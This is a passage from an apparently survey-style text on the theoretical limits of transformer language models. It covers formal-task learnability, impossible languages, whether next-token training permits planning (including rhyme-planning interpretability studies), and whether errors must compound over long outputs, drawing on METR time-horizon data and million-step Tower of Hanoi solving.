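A task counted as easy if a model solved it at the largest size. For most tasks, this meant scoring at least 90 on a scale where 0 matches the best constant guess and 100 is perfect. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a score of 90 is 95% accuracy. The grading was also generous in requiring only one success among five random seeds or, for longer inputs, among all 27 configurations.

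No theory fitted all the results. Predictions of "hard" came true much more often than predictions of "easy". For the small models at the training length, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions in total were right, compared with 47 of 83 "easy" ones. For the pretrained models, the figures were 38 of 40 and 11 of 69. This is roughly what we would expect from the theories, because "easy" usually means only that a solution exists or that no proof rules one out.

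Correct "hard" predictions count for less, though, because most tasks turned out to be hard. Always answering "hard" would have been right on 11 of 19 tasks at the training length, 10 of 16 on longer inputs, and 15 of 17 for the pretrained models, where it would have beaten all seven theories. C-RASP did clearly better than this rule on both kinds of small-model test, so it seems to capture something about what small transformers learn. The evidence that any of the theories predicts what a pretrained model can do is very weak.

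A correct prediction could also rest on the wrong explanation. Four theories predicted that parity would be hard, three of them (Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP) because their idealized transformers cannot express it. But the small models failed to fit even their training examples. When trained on 65,536 examples of 8-bit strings, they scored between 49.7% and 59.1% on a sample of those examples. Only 256 different strings of that length exist, and a network could store that many answers in a table, so the failure came from the optimization, as the sensitivity theory would suggest. The training recipe may also have contributed, since Hahn and Rofin's models did learn parity at 25 bits.

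Two other failures looked like problems with learning. On binary addition, accuracy improved with more data and varied widely between random seeds. Small transformers also failed to learn to tell whether a listed network contains a particular link, until Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and gave feedback on every link instead of only on the final answer. The models then solved the task at every size but one.

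Some predictions that a task would be hard failed because the theory left out something that transformers do. Theories in which a head copies from a single position predict that majority is hard, because they have no way to add up evidence from the whole string. Small transformers learned it and generalized to strings eight times as long. C-RASP, by contrast, counts well but cannot search for something that depends on the content of the current token. It therefore predicts that it is hard to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and output whatever followed it. For "d b a d c a", the last symbol is "a", the previous "a" comes third, and the answer is "d". Small transformers learned this task and generalized to longer inputs in 5 of the 27 configurations.

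Altabaa and colleagues also prove how much the omission limits C-RASP. For a family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m, the length of any C-RASP program that does the lookup must grow at least as fast as 2ᵐ/m, while one ordinary attention head can do it with a width proportional to m. Limits derived from C-RASP, including the one on learning with written steps, may therefore not apply to real models, because the theory's learner may lack something that real models have.

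Chaining lookups was harder for the small models. To make two hops in the example, the model continues from the "d" it found, goes back to the first "d", and outputs "b". All the theories except C-RASP predict that this is easy too, but the models managed two hops only on the shortest inputs and never managed three. C-RASP correctly predicts these failures, but its explanation must be incomplete because it also predicts that the models can't make a single hop.

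Position encodings made a large difference that none of the seven theories explains. Only one of 135 training runs produced a model that could balance one type of bracket, without a depth limit, on longer inputs. That run used no explicit position encoding, as one would expect if the model counts brackets the way the C-RASP program does. The single-hop task needed relative position encodings, and looking up a symbol worked with another encoding. A developer who had tried only one encoding could easily have concluded that transformers cannot do one of these tasks.

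At the largest problem size, the pretrained models reliably solved only two of the tasks: checking whether a symbol was present and checking whether a link was in a list. The small transformers had failed at the second task when trained on final answers alone. But none of the pretrained models could reliably tell whether a string of 128 bits had a majority of ones, which a four-layer network learned to do from scratch. These differences presumably have more to do with the pretrained models' tokenization and training data than with their architecture. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size tested, so these failures are a poor guide to what the same model does when it can write out its steps.

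### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues made a much broader claim about learning in 2024, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Their target is any attempt to produce human-like cognition by learning from data, whatever the architecture. They imagine an engineer with ideal data on human behaviour and any learning method she likes, and argue that she would still fail:

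1. To learn human-like behaviour, she must solve a formal problem: given samples of situations and suitable behaviours, find a program of limited size that behaves suitably noticeably more often than chance.
2. No efficient method can solve that problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.
3. So no efficient method can produce human-like cognition from data.

They prove line 2 by showing that an efficient method would also solve a problem that theorists have shown to be intractable. The program only has to beat chance slightly, a deliberately low standard that makes the result look very strong.

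Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours. The problem known to be hard allows distributions that are arbitrarily hard to learn. Human behaviour is one particular distribution, and nobody has shown that it is one of the hard ones. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases that come up. For example, no method can efficiently learn every function of 100 bits from examples, but a small transformer learns one of them, the majority function.

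This seems to me a decisive objection to the proof as it stands, because nothing in it depends on the behaviour being human.

 The same reasoning would seem to rule out learning chess or English grammar from examples, and models have learned both.

Guerzhoy also describes two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repair would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that the resulting distribution is a hard one. It would also have to account for the learning system's inductive biases, since a system biased towards the right kind of solution may quickly find one that an unbiased search would take far too long to find. The theorem leaves open whether learning human-like cognition is feasible, and neither obstacle shows that it is.

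### Possible and impossible languages

In a 2023 New York Times essay, *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made nearly the opposite complaint, that language models learn too much. They argued that children can acquire only languages with a certain kind of structure, whereas these programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, we can infer little about how people learn English from a model's success with it.

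Chomsky theorized that people have an innate language faculty, which *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes as limiting which human languages are possible. For example, no known language forms a question by reversing all the words of a statement, or marks a verb's tense exactly four words after the verb. Linguists disagree about where the boundary between possible and impossible languages lies, but languages with either of these rules are fairly safe examples of impossible ones.

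The claim follows from the architecture only if a transformer has no relevant inductive bias. Transformers do have some bias, as the work on sensitivity shows, and any learner needs one to generalize. Whether that bias favours human languages is an empirical question.

For *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues made altered versions of an English corpus and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each one. In some versions, they shuffled the words of each sentence, at random or by a fixed rule. In others, they reversed part or all of the sentence, or moved a marker for the verb's number to a place four tokens or four words after the verb. The models generally learned the altered languages less efficiently than the unaltered controls, and had the most trouble with the most disordered versions.

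Some of these comparisons are more informative than others. A random shuffle destroys information, which makes the text harder for any learner to predict, so a worse score is not evidence of bias. A reversible rule, such as writing each sentence backwards, preserves all the information, so an ideal predictor would do equally well on the original and altered text. A difference in scores therefore reveals something about the learner. Even then, the bias may be towards patterns that keep related words close together, including many that no human language uses.

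Tim Hunter raised a related objection in 2025, in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. He argued that the verb-marker experiment doesn't test the contrast that interests linguists, between rules that count words and rules that refer to phrases. In the control, the marker stands right next to the verb, so a model can place it without recognizing any phrases. The experiment therefore compares a short distance with a longer one.

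Later experiments with more languages disagree:

- Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?* (2025), used 12 languages from four families. GPT-2 largely distinguished real languages from their impossible versions, but didn't separate all the real ones from all the impossible ones. Its prediction scores also failed to favour attested orders of words in noun phrases over unattested ones, although a test of generalization did. They conclude that the model has some human-like biases, weaker than those of people.
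- Imry Ziv and colleagues, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), used a similar method with a wider set of languages and alterations. In most cases GPT-2 learned a language and its impossible version equally easily, and they found no systematic separation between the two groups.
- Tianyang Xu and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025), made subtler changes to the word order of English and Japanese. Models were often slower to learn the implausible versions but ended up about as good on some measures.

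The claim of "equal facility" is too strong, since models learn some impossible languages more slowly. But Chomsky and his co-authors may be right about the weaker claim that a transformer's biases don't match a child's. They also say that people cannot acquire such languages in the normal way at all, which is a much greater obstacle than slower learning.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and a different architecture or position encoding could have different biases. Millière argues that this is a reason to run more such experiments with carefully controlled data, because researchers can change a model's biases to test which ones language learning needs. A model that learns an impossible language is as informative for this purpose as one that fails to learn it.

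## Does next-word training keep a model from planning ahead?

Planning here means choosing earlier tokens in light of something that comes later. A person writing a rhyming couplet often plans by picking the rhyme first and then building the line to reach it. Pre-training seems to give a language model no reason to plan, because the loss at each position depends only on the next token. Many people conclude that such a model can only improvise, starting a line and looking for a rhyme when it gets to the end.

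### What the one-token format allows

The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\ldots,x_T)=\prod_{i=1}^{T}p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

*Large Language Models* (2026) derives this rule, the chain rule of probability, by splitting off the last token of a text, then the last token of what remains, and so on. The rule holds for every distribution over texts, including texts that people planned carefully, so the one-token-at-a-time format doesn't rule out any kind of text.

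Correct next-token probabilities also depend on what comes later. Suppose 70% of poets who have written "His hunger was" plan to end the line with "rabbit" and continue with "like a starving", while the other 30% plan to end it with "habit" and continue with "a powerful". The correct probability for "like" is then 70%. To estimate this probability correctly in an unfamiliar poem, a model has to work out, in some form, how the line is likely to end.

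The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but computing them may be infeasible. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proved this with texts that consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. An example is "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)", followed by 1101 for A, B, C and D. Anyone can check such a text quickly by putting in the values. But a model that has seen only the formula must decide whether the next token can be a 1, which means deciding whether any solution starts with 1. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations of values. A model that could always answer correctly would solve satisfiability, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

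If a standard conjecture is true, a model can get these probabilities right for all text lengths only if its size or computing time grows faster than any power of the text's length. The same is true of approximating them to within a constant factor, and more training data doesn't change this.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a simpler example, a number followed by its prime factors. A program can easily produce such a text by picking two primes, say 101 and 103, and multiplying them to get 10,403. A model continuing from 10,403 must factor it, and researchers believe this is infeasible for very long numbers.

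The order of writing causes the difficulty. If a model could first write the two primes in a private scratchpad, it could easily produce the same text. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that their limit does not apply to a model that writes hidden tokens before the visible text.

They also conclude that ordinary autoregressive models (ones that generate text token by token) lack the right structure to capture regularities such as logical coherence. That seems too strong for most text, because the people who write it couldn't solve huge satisfiability problems either. It is more plausible for texts that open with the result of long work, such as a paper that states a theorem on page 1 and proves it on page 30.

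A similar caution applies to poetry. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes exact constraints such as rhyme and metre as "a structural computational obstacle" for plain token-by-token generation. The hard problem is to produce all the lines that satisfy the constraint, each with exactly the right probability, but a poet needs only one good line.

### Why the loss is not short-sighted inside the network

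Training rewards a model for preparing for later tokens, even though each term of the loss concerns only one token. When the model predicts a word such as "rabbit", attention uses vectors the model computed at earlier positions. More useful information in those vectors would have improved the prediction, so the optimizer also adjusts the computations that produced them.

To see this in the mathematics, imagine that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the weights, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The real model uses the same weights everywhere, so the total gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is a sum over all the copies:

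$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

Ordinary training includes both the terms with j = i, which improve the current prediction, and the terms with j > i, which change the computation at position i to reduce the loss at a later position.

Pre-training doesn't reward a model for choosing a token that would make the rest of the text easier to write, because the training text is fixed. Reinforcement learning on whole replies does reward such choices.

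In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how much models use the later-loss terms. They distinguished two explanations for why a model's internal vectors contain information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something useless for the current token because it will help with later ones. In "breadcrumbs", what helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" models by removing the terms with j > i from the gradient.

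They first built a task that requires pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and usually has to return it, but occasionally it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. Ten sines are too many for a small two-layer network to compute at once, so a good strategy is to compute one sine at every position in case a later position needs it. With ordinary training, the model learned this strategy even when the sum was required only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the stored sines were never used. The ordinary model's error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

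On natural text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model typically gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore came from breadcrumbs. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as size increased.

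These models were small and were trained on passages of only 64 tokens. The test also measures something narrower than planning. In the couplet, working out that the line will end in "rabbit" helps to predict the next word, "like", so even a myopic model can learn to do it. A small difference between the two kinds of training shows that models gain little from computations that don't help predict the next word, but they may still look ahead when doing so does help.

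### A path that training fails to find

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) makes a much better case that next-token training limits planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task that looks trivial and found that models trained this way fail at it completely.

The task uses a graph with several separate paths out from one central node. Suppose node 4 is the start, one path runs 4, 12, 31, 9, and the other runs 4, 7, 20, 15. The prompt lists the links in random order: 20→15, 4→12, 31→9, 4→7, 12→31, 7→20. It then gives the start, 4, and the goal, 9. The correct answer is 4, 12, 31, 9.

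Only the step after the start involves a choice, between 12 and 7. An easy way to choose is to work backwards from the goal. Only 31 leads to 9, only 12 leads to 31, and 12 is next to the start. But the model has to output 12 first, so it must work all of this out before it writes anything beyond the start node.

Standard training uses teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens at every position, even if the model would have written different ones. When the model has to predict 31, it can see the correct 12, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 12. It can then find 9 from the link that starts with 31. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

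Once the model has learned the lookup, only the token for the first choice can still train it to work backwards. That token provides little training signal, because a chain of lookups with one wrong step gives an answer no better than a guess, even if the other steps were right. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there would be 100,000 combinations to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn such a chain from this token alone grows exponentially with the chain's length.

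They trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and a model with the non-transformer Mamba architecture, on 200,000 examples for each type of graph. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape and size, their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of paths, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time. A model would get the same score by guessing the first step and then following the links.

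Several further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, even if it was the wrong one. When they trained the models to write the path in reverse, from goal to start, performance rose sharply. They also hid the correct answer tokens during training, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On most graphs, the models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier ones the method worked, and the models learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

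The reversed version shows that the architecture can express and learn the backward method. The failure comes from the combination of this task, this order of writing and teacher forcing.

### Failures of training and failures of generation

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish this failure from the accumulation of small errors over a long reply, a more familiar problem that the computer scientist Yann LeCun has stressed. A model that has learned accurate next-token probabilities can still go wrong in that way after one unlucky token, and software that detects the error and backtracks could then correct it. In the path-finding task, the learned probabilities are themselves wrong at the first choice, so they argue that no such software could help.

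That is not quite right for their own example. A model that picks one of five paths at random and follows it correctly will reach the goal about once in five attempts. A simple program could check the last node and rerun the model until the path was right. But this is search by trial and error, and it would soon take too many attempts on a problem with many such choices in a row.

They also suggest that the same failure affects stories. A novelist who opens with a conflict, then gives a backstory, and finally uses the backstory to resolve the conflict has to think of the backstory before writing the opening. A model in training sees the conflict and the backstory before it has to predict the resolution, so it might learn to deduce resolutions without learning to set them up. It would then write arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings. This is a conjecture, and they acknowledge that it is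 hard to test.

### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that small transformers fail at the original task, even on graphs with only nine nodes. But he found many minor changes that let them learn it, most of which keep both next-token prediction and teacher forcing:

| Change during training | Why it helps, on Frydenlund's account |
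|---|---|
| Hide some of the correct earlier nodes, or replace them with random ones | The model can't always look up the next node from the last one, so it has to follow several links |
| Name a random node on the path in the question, not always its end | Some questions need only one step backwards, and others need more |
| Mix paths of different lengths | Short paths teach steps that long paths also need |
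| Train on branching trees, then test on plain paths | Each fork poses a smaller version of the same choice |

These changes all give the model easier versions of the backward search, so it can learn the search in stages. Some of them leave the lookup shortcut available, which suggests that the shortcut alone doesn't explain the failure. The original task is hard because it includes no problems of intermediate difficulty between looking up one link and doing the complete search.

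Frydenlund also doubts that the task is mainly about planning. In one experiment, he let the models first write out the start and end of every path, in a set order. They could often identify the first nodes but failed to connect them with the right ends. Following a known path to its end involves no choice, so the difficult part seems to be reconstructing a path from a shuffled list of links. A transformer of this kind also can't pass information from later tokens to earlier ones, and the task became learnable when the links of each path appeared in their natural order.

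This means the task provides little evidence against next-token training in general. Ordinary text contains problems of many sizes and often includes intermediate steps, whereas the original experiment deliberately used graphs of one fixed shape and size. But all of Frydenlund's methods worked only on small graphs and failed as the paths became longer or more numerous. He also cites Saparov and colleagues (2025), who found similar trouble with larger graphs of more general shapes. He predicts that the problem will mostly disappear in complex, realistic tasks, but this is untested, as is Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture about novels.

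### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Experiments on trained models can show directly whether next-token training has produced planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, and they expected to find improvisation. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

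To follow the computation, they built a replacement model that approximates the original with millions of "features", internal components that often correspond to a recognizable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", through features for comparisons.

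Because the replacement model only approximates Claude, the researchers tested this account by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude tended to write a line that led to "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", even though this didn't rhyme. In the carrot poem, the "green" intervention worked at the line break but not at any other token they tried.

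The intervention changed the whole line as well as the last word. After a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the added word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases.

This is good evidence that the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but not that it always does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model sometimes improvises or because their tool missed the features. They describe their examples as success cases, and say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

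### How common is it?

Outside researchers can't repeat that experiment because Claude's weights are not public. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its internal vectors over many first lines with each rhyme and multiplied the difference between the averages by 1.5. They then added the result to the vector at either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better.

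Steering changed the final rhyme in nearly all the models, but this alone is weak evidence of planning. If an intervention changes a model's record of how "wing" sounds, the rhyme will change even if the model doesn't choose it until the last word. The words in the middle of the line are more informative. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that word again. The models had no sign that the text was a poem, yet they restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards it.

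They found similar behaviour in answers to questions. A model has to write "an" before it answers "elephant" and "a" before it answers "whale". Steering the model at the end of the question changed the noun and could also change the article before it. They conclude that implicit planning is universal among language models, which is a broad claim given that the evidence comes from rhymes and short answers.

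Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that two ways of looking for a plan can give different results. They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's internal vectors. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, the vector at the line break contained clear information about the rhyme. They then replaced that vector with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the vector had almost no effect.

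The other models keep using information from the last word of the first line and apparently don't use the information stored at the line break. Changing the vector at that last word did change the rhyme. So Claude 3.5 Haiku may be unusual in choosing a word at the line break, although other models could plan in a different way. The estimate for Gemma is also uncertain (95% interval 48% to 78%) because it comes from only five pairs of poems.

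On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. We would expect this if models look far ahead only when the text requires it. Ordinary prose rarely requires a particular word eight tokens ahead, so there may be nothing specific to plan.

### Kambhampati's argument

Having a rhyme in mind is a modest kind of planning. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues mean something more demanding, such as working out a sequence of actions that reliably reaches a goal. Maar and colleagues quote the Kambhampati group's 2024 argument that a system which takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

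The argument is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, but finding a plan can take much more work for one problem than for another of the same length, because there may be more combinations of actions to try. A model that uses the same amount of computation on both must therefore fail at some hard problems or rely on a pattern that happens to fit.

This argument is sound when the model has to complete its plan before its first token, as long as the problems can become hard enough. The path-finding task is a small example, since the first choice requires the entire backward search. But like Sikka and Sikka's argument, it treats a limit on each token as a limit on the whole answer. A model that writes out possible actions, checks them and backtracks can use more tokens on harder problems, as the Sudoku solver did.

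The argument also doesn't rule out planning by rules of thumb. Maar and colleagues point out that people have limited planning abilities too, yet they prepare words ahead as they speak. Finding a rhyme and words that plausibly lead to it doesn't require an exhaustive search, so the rhyming results don't contradict Kambhampati's claim about principled reasoning.

His claim does have some empirical support. Maar and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models showed limited ability to write out plans. These results are good evidence about the models tested, but they don't show that constant time per token caused the limitation.

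## Must errors pile up and falsehoods persist?

A long reply can also go wrong through small slips that accumulate, however good the model's plan is. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put this argument on a single slide. Let e be the probability that a token takes the reply outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same for every token, a reply of n tokens is correct with probability

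$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With e = 0.001, a 5,000-token reply would be correct less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that write token by token are "doomed" and that nobody can make them factual without a major redesign. He repeated this in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

If the model, or the software around it, detects and corrects 99% of the errors, only one token in 100,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the same reply is correct about 95% of the time. The formula does not determine e, so the pessimistic conclusion depends on the value assumed for it.

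### Equal rates, independence and repair

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) lists three premises behind the calculation: every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and errors are never repaired. Some of these premises matter more than others.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attacks the premise of equal rates. It argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens and proposes

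$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where k is the number of key tokens. But unequal rates don't help by themselves. If 50 tokens out of 5,000 each have a 1% chance of error and the rest have none, the reply is right 60.5% of the time. Spreading the same total risk evenly over all 5,000 tokens gives 60.7%. What matters is how k grows. If a reply twice as long contains twice as many key tokens, correct replies still become exponentially rare, whereas a reply that spends most of its length elaborating on a few decisions escapes this.

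Whether errors are independent matters more. Suppose a model averages five errors per 5,000-token reply. If the errors are independent, fewer than 1% of replies have none, but if they come fifty at a time in one reply out of ten, 90% of replies have none. Some errors look independent, such as the carrying errors that Bie and colleagues found in long sums.

The most important premise is that errors are never repaired, which is easy to miss in LeCun's definition of e. A model that writes "17 × 24 is 398. No, it is 408" has made an error, but the reply is still correct if the reader only needs the product. The e in the formula is the rate of unrepaired errors, which may be far lower than the rate of visible errors. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model in which a reply can go off track and come back. If the reply goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability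 r, the chance of being on track levels off at r/(r + e). With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, that is 91%, however long the reply. Miranda proposes to test which of the two fits real systems but reports no results.

### Half-lives and time horizons

Data on AI agents provide a rough test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

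Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human about as well as they fit METR's own curve. Under a constant risk, each agent has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that the agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

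This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The same data are evidence against his claim that only a redesign would help, because the horizon was doubling about every seven months. On Ord's reading, the failure rate was halving just as often, though all the models still wrote one token at a time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours. If the risk of failure is constant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at a rate of about 1.2% per minute of human work and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 0.1%.

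The 12-hour figure is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Whether the risk really is constant is harder to say. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the idea after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data:

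$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, λ sets the time scale, and k describes how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Compared with a constant risk, a falling risk predicts more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. This curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives, and the data don't clearly favour either curve.

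But the risk can seem to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within every task. Suppose that half of all tasks, at every length, are hard enough to give an agent a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half give it a half-life of 1,000 minutes. Its overall success rate drops to 75% on 10-minute tasks, but between 100 and 200 minutes it falls only from 47% to 44%. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proved that curves of METR's type can never rule out a risk that rises during a task.

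Zhao avoids the problem by comparing two runs of a short task with one run of a task twice as long. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a 60-minute task. If the risk falls as the agent works, the single long run should succeed more often, because its second half is safer than a fresh start. Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model in METR's records. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed towards rising risk. In the newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, which these data cannot confirm.

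### Models misled by their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured errors step by step. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model was given one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time.

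If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, its chance of having made no errors falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. LeCun's formula therefore also gives a reason for optimism, since a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer task. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below 50% within 15 turns, and its accuracy on each step declined as it went along.

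To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not their main problem. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the lower accuracy at turn 100 fell, and larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues suspect that next-token training causes the effect, because the most likely continuation of a text full of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

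So the errors in this experiment are not independent, and the dependence makes the results worse than LeCun's formula predicts. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or the software may have helped by removing their earlier reasoning from the text. Removing old turns also helped the models that did not write out their reasoning, but asking those models to check their own answers did not fully fix the problem.

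Sinha and colleagues then gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not handle more than six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. GPT-5's result implies roughly one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps.

Newer models still fail on long outputs when they can't reason first. *Staying on Task* (2026) reports a test in which seven open models, told not to think, had to produce documents of about 61,000 tokens with every item correct. Four of the models never succeeded in 240 attempts. The best, DeepSeek V4 Flash, succeeded 17.1% of the time. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every token, that would be about one error in 35,000 tokens, so even such rare errors would spoil most documents of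 this length. Errors can also persist in conversations. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

### A million steps without an error

One wrong move spoils a solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and with 20 disks the solution takes more than a million moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, to make every move correctly. They called the model separately for each move, with a prompt that contained a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to give the next move and the resulting position. Because no prompt contained the full history, the model had no old mistakes to imitate.

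For each move, the software collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of any other. If an answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of being correct. Without voting, that chance would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. The lead required for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

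Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. In two preliminary runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move went wrong both times, but in the full run some moves were much harder than others, and one needed 18 rounds. The software therefore discarded any answer that was very long or badly formatted, as a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Voting also has to happen at every step. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on whole answers helped only slightly, and Meyerson and colleagues calculated that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

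The model was an ordinary token-by-token one, so LeCun's formula did not rule out the result. But the researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and a line of text could describe the whole situation. Few real tasks divide up so neatly, and how to find such a division automatically remains an open question. A single model can also repair errors in its own text. Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku solver completed searches of a million tokens or more, which would be practically impossible if one token in 1,000 did lasting damage.

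### Hallucination and computability

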